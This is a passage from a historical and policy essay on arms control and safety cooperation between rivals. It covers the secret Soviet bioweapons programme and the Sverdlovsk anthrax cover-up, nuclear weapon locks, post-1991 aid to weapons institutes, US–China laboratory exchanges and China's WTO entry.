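The Soviet Union had its own safety rules for recombinant DNA by the end of the 1970s, and some Soviet laboratories seem to have followed the same approach in practice. In 1986 Evgeniy Sverdlov of the Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry in Moscow told American visitors that his institute had designed a new laboratory to the "P-III" level and was bringing it close to "P-IV". These are the two strictest grades on the scale that the US National Institutes of Health introduced after Asilomar. He said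 the laboratory had cost five million dollars on top of the spending in roubles, and invited the visitors to inspect it once it opened. We can't generalise from one scientist's description of one laboratory to the whole country, but foreign currency was scarce, so spending it on the laboratory suggests that the safety measures weren't just for show.

Containment is a self-protective norm, so Soviet biologists could adopt it without trusting anyone in America.

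The organisers at Asilomar kept deliberate misuse off the agenda. They knew that biological warfare worried many participants but feared that discussing it would cause alarm, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The reason they gave was that a treaty already covered biological warfare.

### A ban without inspectors

That treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, forbids states from developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling germ weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in 1972, and it came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The convention allows work on vaccines and other defences, sets no numerical limit on how much of a germ a state may hold, and provides for no inspections.

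Satellites are little help in detecting germ-weapons programmes, though they could count missile launchers and spot a radar in Siberia. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, explains that a germ-weapons plant has few features visible from outside, and that even inside it is hard to tell military work from peaceful work. Complying with the ban was therefore a sacrifice, while the chance of detecting a violation was near zero, far below the threshold at which such a norm can hold in the game described earlier.

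Soviet leaders had decided to break the Biological Weapons Convention before they signed it. In 1971 the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a secret decree that launched a modern weapons programme based on the new biology. In 1972, the year they signed, the Council of Ministers set up a secret interagency council under the Soviet Academy of Sciences to supervise the work. A further decree in 1973 created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation that ran much of the programme. Many of its plants did make medicines and veterinary products, which helped hide the weapons work.

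According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, the Soviet Union launched FERMENT, a weapons project using recombinant DNA, before the Asilomar meeting. In 1975 the secret council approved a proposal to alter the genes of germs in five ways to make them better weapons.

Meanwhile, diplomats were formally extending the ban. After Asilomar, David Baltimore, one of its organisers, discussed with an American arms-control official whether the convention could be read to outlaw recombinant-DNA weapons, and the first review conference adopted that reading in 1980. The geneticist Lederberg had worried in a 1977 memo that wholly synthetic DNA might escape the treaty's wording, and suggested that Washington declare any hostile use of it forbidden. The Soviet Union endorsed the norm in words throughout this period, even as the wording became stricter.

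Estimates of the programme's size depend heavily on Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat. The CIA and the US Defense Department thought he exaggerated how much the programme could produce, though later visits to the plants revealed enormous capacity. Smithson, who visited 16 of the sites and interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists, estimates that the programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 people. Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives Alibek's figure of about 70,000 people. Biopreparat employed some 40,000 of them, of whom only about 9,000 were scientists and engineers. The programme studied around 50 disease agents and made weapons from about a dozen.

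The programme overlapped with open science at several points. Five institutes of the Academy of Sciences did weapons research, and the academy provided cover for the supervising council. Most people inside the programme knew little about it. New recruits often took ordinary-sounding jobs studying how viruses or bacteria cause disease, and were puzzled when managers told them not to talk to the laboratory next door. If they rose to the second level of secrecy, they were told that the work was a defence against an aggressive American programme. They learned that it was offensive only if they reached the third level.

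Few Soviet weapons scientists ever met a foreigner, and Smithson writes that only a handful of the most trusted could travel abroad. Yet ordinary medical exchanges grew in the same years. At the Moscow summit of May 1972, American and Soviet leaders signed a health agreement covering cancer, heart disease and environmental health, according to Washington University's *Comrades in Science*. One American who attended a biophysics congress in Moscow that August learned much later that a guide had been a "spotter", someone who picked out foreigners for the KGB to cultivate. The Soviet state could use the exchanges to watch American scientists while keeping its own weapons scientists away from them.

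### Why the American renunciation did not persuade Moscow

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stockpile. Two years later the Soviet leadership did roughly the opposite. National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* tries to explain why.

In the late 1960s, Soviet nuclear forces were well established, and the military had begun to regard germ weapons as less important. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist with good connections in the Kremlin and the armed forces, changed the military's mind with a paper arguing that the country needed to use the latest biotechnology for weapons. Biopreparat's director later described such weapons as a surprise advantage that cost a tiny fraction of what other arms did.

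Nixon's decision was also a poor signal, because a country with thousands of nuclear warheads could give up germ weapons without losing much. Moscow could watch the destruction of the known stockpile but could not check for a hidden one. The Soviet government was about to sign the convention and break it, so it had little reason to expect Washington to comply.

The United States made matters worse by lying. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has described how American intelligence used double agents, among them the Soviet military intelligence general Dmitri Polyakov, to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its germ-weapons work. Another part of the American government was meanwhile asking the Soviet Union to believe that the United States had renounced that work. The Soviet leadership stepped up its own programme in January 1973, at about the time the false reports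 arrived. The false reports cannot easily explain the original 1971 decree, but they gave the people running the programme a good argument for expanding it.

The Soviet belief that American biodefence was a cover for weapons work lasted for decades. It is unclear how far the top leaders believed it, since the programme's managers clearly stood to gain from the story. Scientists lower down were told it as fact, and real American activity made it plausible. US military interest in recombinant DNA grew in the years after Asilomar, and by 1986 the Pentagon was spending about $40 million a year on biological defence. The convention permitted that work, but defensive research often starts with the same germs that a weapon would use.

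### Moscow, October 1986

On 8 and 9 October 1986, a few days before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, a delegation from the US National Academy of Sciences met Soviet colleagues at the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow to discuss biological weapons. The institute's director, Ovchinnikov, was abroad and sent his regrets. The Americans did not know that he had helped to start the programme they hoped to prevent.

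The minutes of the National Academy of Sciences (1986) list seven Americans. Their leader was Joshua Lederberg, the president of Rockefeller University, who had advised the US government during the negotiation of the convention. The others included a cancer researcher, a molecular biologist, two physicians and a political scientist. Sverdlov led eleven Soviet participants. Most were well-known biologists, but V. I. Ustinov came from the Foreign Ministry and O. M. Lisov from the Ministry of Defence, so the meeting was closer to Track 1.5 than to a private talk among scientists. Lederberg wrote in private notes a few days later that Lisov had not spoken and that the Soviet side had videotaped everything.

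The two delegations agreed almost at once that biological weapons were extremely dangerous and had no rational military use for a superpower, and that no one should develop them. They also agreed that neither country had used them in recent history and that both wanted to keep them from third parties. Yuri Schvedkov, a Soviet political scientist, said he did not think anyone was violating the convention.

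The harder discussion was about how to recognise a violation. Lederberg argued that defining a violation might be harder than detecting one, because medical research and weapons research use nearly the same tools, and because a forbidden plant need not be much larger than a permitted laboratory. John Steinbruner, the American political scientist, said they could not restrict the technology as the ABM Treaty had done, and would have to determine intentions instead. Both sides settled on openness as the answer. Sverdlov said that if he were in frequent contact with Alexander Rich, an American biologist in the room, and somebody accused Rich of developing weapons, he would know enough about Rich's work to dismiss the charge.

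The Americans were candid about their own programme. When Schvedkov brought up press reports of rising Pentagon spending, Lederberg confirmed the figures and left behind a report to Congress that described the research. He said that Americans assumed the worst because they lacked similar information from the Soviet side, and that this could drive a technology race within the limits of the treaty.

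Ustinov complained that at a review conference the previous month, the United States had been the first to object when the Soviet Union proposed legally binding measures to strengthen compliance. Rich replied that the Americans may have feared that reopening the treaty would weaken it. An observer comparing the two governments' positions at the 1986 conference might have concluded that the Soviet Union was keener on verification.

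On the second morning the group discussed Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals where anthrax had killed dozens of people in April 1979. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Vladimir Nikiforov, a physician whom the Health Ministry had sent to treat the victims, lectured for two hours and showed autopsy slides. He said that contaminated bone meal had infected livestock and that people had then bought the meat on the black market. He counted 17 cases of skin anthrax and 79 of intestinal anthrax, and said that 64 of the intestinal patients had died.

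Some of the Soviet delegates said they had learned about the outbreak only while preparing for the meeting, and they were as interested in the lecture as the visitors were. The Americans praised the Soviets for their new openness, and asked for and got another two-hour session with Nikiforov and an assistant. Lederberg called the release of information a major positive step.

The story had some gaps. Nikiforov acknowledged that 98 percent of human anthrax cases in the Soviet Union were of the skin, and that doctors could not fully explain this outbreak. He also could not explain why so few of the people who presumably ate the meat fell ill. Neither he nor his assistant knew first-hand where the victims had lived or how they had caught the disease. Even so, Lederberg wrote in his notes that he was left in "very little doubt" that the doctors were describing an epidemic of intestinal anthrax.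 He thought it would be extremely imprudent for the United States to keep citing the epidemic as a violation of the treaty.

Lederberg was more careful about the military laboratory. He wrote that he had heard nothing that settled what went on there, and suggested testing Soviet openness by asking for some form of inspection. That was a good test, but he had no power to carry it out.

According to Smithson, Gorbachev approved a five-year plan in the winter of 1987 to spend about a billion dollars on the weapons programme. The plan covered new agents, two new production plants and a greater capacity to make smallpox.

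### How the truth about Sverdlovsk came out

The outbreak began when staff at Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, failed to replace a ventilation filter. About 100 grams of dried anthrax escaped and drifted over neighbourhoods downwind. Within ten days, a district epidemiologist was telling local doctors that contaminated meat was the cause.

American intelligence had most of this information early. A Defense Intelligence Agency assessment of March 1980 drew on four Soviet informants, the most important a physician who had talked to doctors treating the victims. The agency kept to its view, and its *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* includes a section on the events of 1979. But reports from secret informants were hard to check, and many American scientists distrusted them. The scientific talks gave those sceptics a detailed and plausible alternative explanation.

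Defectors and, after the Soviet collapse, the Russian government confirmed that the programme had existed. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected in October 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. Alibek followed in 1992. In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged that the country had run an offensive programme and ordered it to end. The next month he said publicly that the military had caused the deaths at Sverdlovsk, where he had been the regional Communist Party chief at the time.

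A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson went to the city in 1992 and 1993. Meselson had heard the meat story from Soviet health officials in August 1986 and passed it on to Lederberg's delegation before it left for Moscow. His team interviewed survivors and the families of the dead and worked out where each victim had been in the first days of April 1979. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran from the military compound to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died of anthrax in villages farther along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.

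Tainted meat would have made people ill wherever it was sold, rather than along the path of the wind. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue and notes from 42 of the victims, which showed the chest damage that inhaled spores cause.

The official Soviet account was fairly accurate about the number of deaths but wrong about how people had caught the disease, which was the one point that mattered for the treaty. A visitor who checked only whether the doctors' account was consistent would have had trouble catching the lie, because most of what the doctors described was true.

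### The inspections of the 1990s

Pasechnik's account led the American and British governments to confront Gorbachev in private. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied doing any offensive work. A Soviet team that included Alibek toured American sites that December. Alibek had believed that the United States had a secret weapons programme, but the abandoned buildings he saw convinced him that it did not. This is probably the clearest case in the episode of contact changing an important person's mind. The visit that changed it required access to the buildings and came twenty years after the decision it might have influenced.

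In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain issued a joint statement on biological weapons, which began what became known as the trilateral process. On paper, the statement represented the highest level of adoption. Russia confirmed that it had stopped offensive research, and the three governments agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with interviews and sampling, and to military sites later.

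Teams visited civilian sites in all three countries in 1993 and 1994. Russia insisted on full reciprocity, and its inspectors searched American and British facilities, including commercial ones, for evidence of a matching Western programme. The governments could not agree on terms for access to military laboratories, and by the mid-1990s the talks had stalled. Western inspectors had not entered Compound 19 or the other main military sites under the agreement. In December 1998 American and Russian military officials agreed in principle to exchange visits to their biodefence laboratories, which shows how little the earlier promise had achieved. In 2022 the US government was still accusing Russia of running an offensive programme.

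Russian behaviour did change in these years, but most of the change was probably due more to a lack of money than to the agreement. Funding for the whole complex collapsed after 1991. Vector, a large virology centre in Siberia, lost an estimated 3,500 staff between the late 1980s and 1994.

### What the contacts were worth

Defenders can reply, with some justification, that the scientific exchanges prepared the ground for what came later. Lederberg noted at the time that the 1986 meeting introduced a group of Soviet civilian biologists to a problem that most of them had never had to think about. His notes also proposed ways to check the Sverdlovsk story, including visiting the city and interviewing local doctors, survivors and victims' families. Meselson's team later did more or less that, and Meselson could draw on contacts he had made in the 1980s.

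The talks also became more specific. In London in April 1989, the two academies' groups sorted disease agents into three classes by danger, with a limit on how much of each a laboratory could hold for research (participants are listed in the minutes, National Academy of Sciences 1989). They quickly agreed on how to classify the agents. When they met again in Moscow that October, a Soviet colonel, K. Rayevskiy, objected that the American limits were too generous and estimated that they would allow as much as 500 tons of anthrax. His objection was sound, since a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk could make 300 tons in ten months and might have operated within such a limit.

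The minutes of that October meeting (National Academy of Sciences, 1989) also record a Soviet proposal for each country to set up a parliamentary committee to monitor compliance at home and inspect the other country. Committee members would have permanent visas. The next day the Americans visited a military medical institute in Leningrad, where the director told them it did no classified work. Anyone designing inspections in 1992 could build on several years of such discussions.

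But the weapons programme went on throughout. In the autumn of 1989, scientists at Obolensk, near Moscow, watched a presentation on an engineered germ that gave guinea pigs one illness and then paralysed them with another. Alibek and the general in charge of the military side were updating the list of agents for use in war. Pasechnik defected within weeks of the October meeting and told the British far more in a few months than the academies had learned in four years.

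The friendship between the academies was of some use later. In 1995 Biopreparat's director unexpectedly invited the American academy to a meeting, and a workshop and joint research projects followed, according to the National Academies' *Acceptable Limits on Biological Research* (2022). The academy's reputation in Moscow may have helped it get the invitation, but the director acted mainly because other Russian institutes were earning Western money in return for access and his was not. The laboratory aid Russia received after 1991 is therefore weak evidence of what talks achieved while the Soviet state was still strong and solvent.

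The exchanges also did harm by leading respected American scientists to believe a false account of a real violation. One of them came to think that his government should stop raising the issue. The US government remained suspicious, so the harm was probably small. It would have been greater if the scientists had been the government's only source of information.

On balance, the contacts helped in working out what an inspection should look like, but gave almost no help in finding out whether one was needed. They plausibly sped up the inquiry once Russia allowed one. I know of no evidence that they slowed the weapons programme, and the spending decisions of the late 1980s suggest they did not.

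### Sincere scientists and a secret programme

Many of the Soviet biologists at the 1986 meeting may have been sincere. The minutes do not show which of them knew about the programme, and it would be unfair to assume that they all did. The Foreign Ministry had first briefed them as a group about a week earlier. The only delegate who did not speak was the one with the closest ties to the armed forces.

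An honest denial is therefore evidence only if the speaker would know the truth. Suppose an American thinks there is an even chance that the Soviet Union has a secret programme. If the Soviet delegates would know about a programme, and would have a two-in-three chance of letting something slip over two days, then two days without a slip should lower the American's estimate from 50 to 25 percent. If the state has kept them ignorant, they will be equally reassuring whether or not the programme exists, and the estimate should stay at 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but the point does not depend on them.

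Sverdlov's remark about Rich fails for the same reason. Knowing a colleague well helps in judging an accusation against that colleague, but it is almost no help in judging one against a government that employs tens of thousands of other people at closed facilities. The physicists of the 1960s had an easier task because a Soviet colleague could check their argument without knowing any secrets, whereas the biologists were trying to establish a fact about Soviet conduct.

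The comparison with the physicists also suggests that a dialogue can reach people with access to the leadership and still fail, because an adviser's standing adds weight to whatever the adviser recommends. Ovchinnikov had that access, along with an academy post and an international reputation, and he used it to argue for the weapons.

Civilian scientists can therefore adopt a norm sincerely while their state breaks it without their knowledge. The secret institutes ignored the ban on weapons but adopted the containment norm. Many of the weapons laboratories had airlocks, filtered air, negative pressure and protective suits, because their staff did not want to die from the agents they worked with. They still had accidents. A scientist at Vector died in 1988 after pricking himself with a needle contaminated with Marburg virus while wearing only thin gloves, and in Sverdlovsk a missing filter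 killed dozens of Soviet citizens. Moscow had faced very few consequences for breaking the weapons ban up to then, while a single lapse in containment was enough to kill its own people and expose it to the charge of breaking the ban.

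## Giving a rival safety techniques, equipment and money

Soviet weapons laboratories took steps to contain their germs without foreign persuasion. A state that already fears an accident or a theft may lack only a design, equipment or money. A rival can supply all three, and has a selfish reason to do so when a stolen warhead or an escaped germ could harm its own people.

Norms of this sort protect the state that adopts them, so the main obstacle is suspicion. The recipient may wonder whether a donated lock contains a hidden switch or whether the visiting engineer is a spy, and the donor may worry about strengthening an enemy.

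### A lock on the bomb

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The soldiers holding the weapon cannot arm it until their superiors send the code. The lock guards against a rogue officer, a thief or an ally who seizes the weapon. It does not restrain a leader who has the code. It also does not prevent an accidental detonation in a fire, because that depends on the rest of the weapon's design.

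By the early 1960s the United States had spread nuclear weapons among NATO forces in Europe, and some were on allied aircraft and missiles. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all these weapons, including those with American units. According to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he chose one of several options in a memo from Jerome Wiesner, the science adviser who later argued in Moscow against missile defences. American officials would soon pass on this precaution, which their own country had only just adopted.

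In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the coded locks in a speech at an arms-control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy them. He shared the idea and the reasons for it, but the United States did not provide the engineering details or an actual lock. The idea was probably enough, since a country that could build a hydrogen bomb could also build a coded switch.

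The Soviet Union already tightly controlled its warheads, at first by storing many of them apart from their missiles under separate guard. This became impractical as it put more missiles on constant alert. Over the following years it fitted coded locks and gave the General Staff in Moscow control of the codes. The US Navy resisted such locks on its submarine missiles for decades, so the United States did not fully follow the norm it was promoting.

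The Soviet locks came after the speech in Ann Arbor and used the same basic idea, but it is unclear how, or how much, the speech influenced the Soviet decision. The Communist Party had long worried about disobedient officers and already understood the danger. The disclosure may have saved Soviet engineers some time, or reassured Soviet generals that a lock would not necessarily make a weapon unreliable.

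### When the technique needs hands-on help

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared several attempts of this kind, covering American dealings with the Soviet Union (later Russia), China and Pakistan. The United States had some interest in the safety of each country's arsenal, but it shared far more with some than with others. Ding attributes the difference to a combination of how much hands-on detail the technique needs and how much the two sides trust each other.

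A state can adopt some safety techniques from a general description. Others depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and can't fully write down. An advanced lock sits deep inside the warhead, so an engineer who helps fit one has to know how that warhead works. Either the donor reveals parts of its own design as an example, or the recipient shows its design to a rival. Neither will do so without trust, which Ding thinks grows out of repeated contact between technical experts.

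The Soviet Union needed very little trust to use the basic idea in the 1960s. In the 1990s, Russian and American weapons scientists took on more detailed work after visits between their laboratories had built confidence. The United States withheld help from China that would have required similar closeness. After 2001 it gave Pakistan money, training and equipment for guarding its nuclear sites, but not its advanced locks. American officials feared revealing too much about weapon design, and Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might let Washington disable their weapons.

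The law was also an obstacle. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states make nuclear weapons, and it recognises as nuclear powers only countries that tested a device before 1967. China tested one in 1964 and so qualifies, but Pakistan does not. American officials nevertheless cited the treaty as their reason for refusing China. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 and brought back a request for help with permissive action links. The Department of Energy turned it down, a decision Agnew thought very short-sighted.

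Ding's explanation fits these cases well, but there are only a few of them, and trust is hard to separate from the other differences between them. Russia in the 1990s was poor as well as better trusted, and its government had stopped treating the United States as its main enemy. It also matters which people trust each other. By 1994, Chinese and American weapons scientists had been visiting each other for more than a decade and got on well, but most officials in Washington did not share their confidence, and officials decided what the scientists could work on.

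### Aid to weapons institutes after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, its weapons scientists quickly became poor. At Obolensk, one of the main germ-weapons institutes, the annual budget fell from about $25 million in 1991 to $2.5 million in 1999. Senior scientists told GAO auditors that they earned between $40 and $80 a month, according to *Biological Weapons* (2000), a GAO report to the US Congress. American officials feared that these scientists would sell their skills to Iran or to terrorists.

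A programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar was already helping the former Soviet states to secure or destroy nuclear weapons and material. From 1992, American nuclear laboratories also worked directly with their Russian counterparts. Help for the biologists began in 1994, mostly through the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up to give weapons scientists civilian work.

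The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* describes four kinds of biological project. Joint research paid former weapons scientists to work with Americans on subjects such as vaccines. Biosafety projects made laboratories safer to work in. Biosecurity projects gathered dangerous germs in fewer places and restricted access to them. Dismantlement projects removed weapons equipment and buildings. Officials expected the safety and security work to cost between $5 million at a small centre and $15 million at a large one.

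The sums were small at first. GAO counted about $20 million between 1994 and 1999, which supported more than 2,200 people, at least 745 of them senior weapons scientists. That comes to roughly $9,000 each over six years, and some of it stayed in the United States. The Energy Department's programme also covered nuclear and chemical scientists, and GAO had found that only about 37 percent of its money reached the institutes. But $9,000 was more than nine years' pay for a scientist earning $80 a month, so even a fraction of it could keep someone at work.

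Washington then planned to spend about $220 million from 2000 to 2004. Half was for more civilian research, $40 million was for safety and security, and $39 million was for dismantlement in Russia if Moscow agreed. The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) estimates that some 7,000 Russian specialists eventually took part in programmes to redirect them to civilian work. It also estimates that the two countries spent well over $1 billion on all joint work in the life sciences from 1997, though much of that had nothing to do with weapons.

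The clearest result was in Kazakhstan, where the United States paid to dismantle the huge anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, at a projected cost of $10 million. In Russia, it paid for fences, sensors and cameras at Obolensk and at the virology centre Vector, and for training their guards. This made germs harder to steal, though a thief could still hide a sample in a vial the size of a thumbnail.

Some evidence suggests that the grants also kept scientists from working for dangerous customers. Officials at three of the six institutes that GAO visited said they had turned down suspicious research proposals from other countries because they had promised the Americans they would, though they had a strong incentive to tell their funders this. The State and Defense Departments said they had evidence of similar effects at 15 institutes, but it was secret. Scientists were also meant to start earning their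 own living, but this was slower to happen. By 2000, none of the Energy Department's biotechnology projects had produced anything that a company could sell.

The grants also bought access. By 2000, Americans had been inside more than 30 of about 50 civilian institutes that had once worked on weapons. The Defense Department said the visits gave it high confidence that institutes like Vector were not doing offensive work at the time. The institutes had partly opened themselves to outside checks in return for money, while the trilateral inspections were stalled.

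Russia still kept Americans out of at least four military institutes, where American officials suspected that offensive research continued. Only institutes that took the money promised to give up weapons work. The aid therefore produced the most openness at institutes that had the least to hide, or that needed the money too much to keep hiding it.

### Why Russia ended it

In 2011 Russia announced that it would leave the Moscow science centre in 2015. In 2012 it told Washington that it would not extend the Nunn–Lugar programme in Russia beyond 2013. Joint work on guarding Russian nuclear material mostly ended soon after relations broke down over Ukraine in 2014.

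Russia's official reason for leaving the science centre was that it no longer had underemployed weapons scientists who needed civilian work. This was at least partly true. The Russian state could pay its scientists again, and the arrangement had come to look like charity. The National Research Council acknowledges that the early projects resembled foreign aid. Russian officials had also wanted research on everyday problems in health and farming, while the Americans cared most about dangerous germs.

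The cooperation was already shrinking before Russia withdrew. Joint spending on the life sciences fell from a peak of more than $150 million a year in the early 2000s to about $25 million by 2011, partly because the United States cut back as projects finished. American managers had usually concentrated on completing a project and considered only afterwards how the institute would maintain the improvements, such as fences and cameras, which someone must pay to repair long after the foreign engineers have left. We know much less about what happened to this equipment than about what it cost.

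### The exchange with China's nuclear laboratories

The American programme in Russia encouraged Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, to try something similar in China. When he toured a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing in March 1994, he found its safety and security practices lax or non-existent. He and his colleagues also worried about China's nuclear weapons, concluding that the country relied on careful handling to prevent accidents and had apparently not built one-point safety into its warheads. A one-point-safe warhead will not produce a significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off by accident at a single point.

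Chinese weapons scientists said they were interested in working on such problems. The State Department approved an exchange between the laboratories in July 1994 but limited it to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and guarding nuclear material. Officials from six American agencies supervised it. As civilian laboratories took over much of the work, Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with the Chinese weapons designers. Workshops began in 1996, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine guards, sensors and accounting into one system for protecting nuclear material.

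Seven months later, a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox completed a secret report concluding that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced warheads. Press stories about spying at Los Alamos followed in March 1999. The laboratory dismissed one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, who later pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information but was never charged with espionage. China cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and Congress and US agencies strongly discouraged attempts to renew it.

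The exchange was probably not the source of the leak, because an informant had given the CIA evidence of the stolen designs in 1995, before the first workshop. The leak could still have come from informal visits between scientists, which went back to 1978. In April 1999, a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that China had obtained secret warhead information by spying, and thought the information had probably sped up Chinese work. But the panel saw potential value in contacts between the laboratories, including for nuclear safety, and called for a separate assessment of them. Hecker complains that the government ignored this part of the panel's findings.

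From 2004, Hecker and Chinese colleagues tried to restart the exchange. General Qian Shaojun, who then ran China's nuclear weapons research, insisted on an American letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. The responsible American official could get agreement on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Qian refused to compromise, partly because the Cox Report had also humiliated China's weapons scientists. Their own relatives seemed to believe that the scientists had stolen their achievements. The attempt failed over the letter's wording, although both governments wanted at least some of the cooperation.

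Civilian work resumed. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker's Chinese colleagues had at first told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, and they changed their minds only after several visits and workshops. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. Official cooperation has since stopped, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that held unofficial talks with Chinese experts at the centre in July 2026.

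Hecker witnessed most of this first-hand, but he is also an advocate for a programme he helped to create. His account of the programme's most important result is inconsistent. He writes that the later cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but also that the Americans do not know how much the weapons complex adopted, because they lost contact with it. The improvement at civilian sites is well supported. For military sites, his more cautious statement seems more reliable.

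### Would safer weapons be easier to use?

One objection to safety aid is that a government may deploy more weapons, or keep them readier to fire, once it trusts them not to go off by mistake. Suppose a country has 100 warheads, each with a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an accidental or unauthorised explosion, for a total risk of about 1 percent a year. If a new technique removes nine-tenths of the risk from each warhead, the country would have to deploy about 1,000 of them to bring the total risk back to 1 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that a good safety technique can reduce the total risk even if it makes a government a good deal less cautious.

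The objection is stronger for deliberate use. A lock does not stop a leader from ordering an attack in a panic, and keeping warheads on high alert gives that leader less time to think. If locks make a government comfortable with higher alert, they could raise the risk of such an attack even as they lower the risk of an unauthorised one.

There is little evidence either way. Kennedy's order covered weapons already in Europe and those the United States had yet to send, so the locks did not stop deployment, but this doesn't show that they encouraged it. The Soviet Union introduced locks and raised its alert level in roughly the same period, and the higher alert may well have created the need for the locks. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so we can't compare how often states with and without locks have done so.

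The danger also depends on the kind of help. Better guards and stronger doors at a storage site protect weapons only while they stay there, so such help gives a government no reason to send its weapons into the field.

### Does safety help leak capability?

The other objection is that a donor can't improve a rival's safety without also improving its weapons. GAO gave good reasons to worry about this in Russia. Grants for research on dangerous germs could preserve weapons skills, and an animal-breeding centre that the Americans had improved could also serve weapons research. Money for one institute might free Russian funds for another that was closed to Americans. Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of the Soviet programme, believed that its old managers tolerated foreign funding because it kept their institutes intact.

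American agencies acknowledged these risks but thought leaving the scientists without work was more dangerous. They paid grants directly into individual bank accounts, reviewed every project in advance and planned to place American scientists in the most sensitive laboratories, at a cost of about $250,000 a year each. GAO did not assess how well these safeguards worked. None of them could stop a scientist from later taking new skills to a closed military institute. There is no public evidence that this happened on a large scale, but outsiders would have had little chance of detecting it.

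The important transfer of knowledge to China may have been legal. Hecker argues that Chinese visitors wanted to learn how Americans ran a weapons laboratory more than they wanted any particular secret, and that China later rebuilt its weapons complex along American lines. He uses this to show that China did not succeed simply by stealing, but it also supports the critics, because it means that ordinary scientific contact helped a rival build better weapons institutions. However, most of that learning came from visits, universities and published research, and very little of it required a workshop on guarding plutonium.

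Information also flowed to the United States. Agnew brought home rock samples from the Chinese test site that Los Alamos wanted for studying how underground explosions shake the ground. Three of the five Americans who toured the site in 1990 had links to foreign intelligence analysis, and their Chinese hosts knew it.

The risk of a leak is greatest where the safety technique and the weapon share a design. China's tests in the 1990s produced warheads that were smaller and lighter as well as safer, so detailed American help with warhead safety could easily have helped China make them smaller and lighter too. A general description of a lock, or a method of counting stored plutonium, gives away much less. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) favors cooperation on incident reporting over technical help with AI for the same reason.

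Withholding help doesn't necessarily keep a rival from getting it elsewhere. By 1994 Los Alamos suspected that Russia had helped China with permissive action links. Chinese and Russian weapons institutes had begun working together in 1992, and Hecker's reading of Russian sources suggests that the work concentrated on weapons science rather than safety. The American refusal to help may therefore have done little to slow China's weapons programme and left China with a partner that paid less attention to accidents.

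## Expecting trade to change a rival: China and the World Trade Organization

Locks, fences and grants affect how a rival handles particular weapons. In the 1990s American leaders hoped that trade would change far more in China, eventually including how its government worked. Political change would have mattered for safety too. The Soviet government, for example, could lie about the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk for more than a decade partly because no newspaper, court or opposition party could pursue the story.

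China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 11 December 2001. The WTO sets rules for most international trade and judges disputes between its members, so by joining, China agreed to let it judge some Chinese laws.

### What Clinton promised and what he hoped

According to the theory behind the hope, trade and foreign investment let people earn a living outside the state. Some of them join a middle class that wants clear laws and fair courts to protect its homes and businesses from officials. Eventually they also want a say in making the laws, and the government gives way because repression would damage the economy it relies on. South Korea and Taiwan seemed to support this theory, since both grew rich through exports under authoritarian governments and became democracies in the late 1980s and the 1990s.

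President Clinton applied this theory to China in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (2000). He wanted Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations, which would end the yearly review of its trade status. China could join the WTO whatever Congress decided, but American companies would miss some of the benefits if Congress refused.

Clinton argued that foreign competition would shrink China's state-owned firms, which gave many people jobs, housing and schools for their children. As workers left these firms, the Communist Party would have fewer ways to control them. Mobile phones and the internet would bring in outside ideas, and Clinton joked that Beijing's attempts to control the internet were like trying to nail jelly to a wall. People used to making their own economic choices would then demand more say in politics.

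He was definite about the economic terms. Chinese tariffs on goods from telecommunications equipment to cars would fall by half or more within five years. American firms could sell in China without moving factories there or handing over technology, and an international body could rule against China for violations. Clinton (2000) told legislators the same day, in *Letter to Congress Advocating Granting China Permanent Normal Trade Relations*, that the agreement was enforceable.

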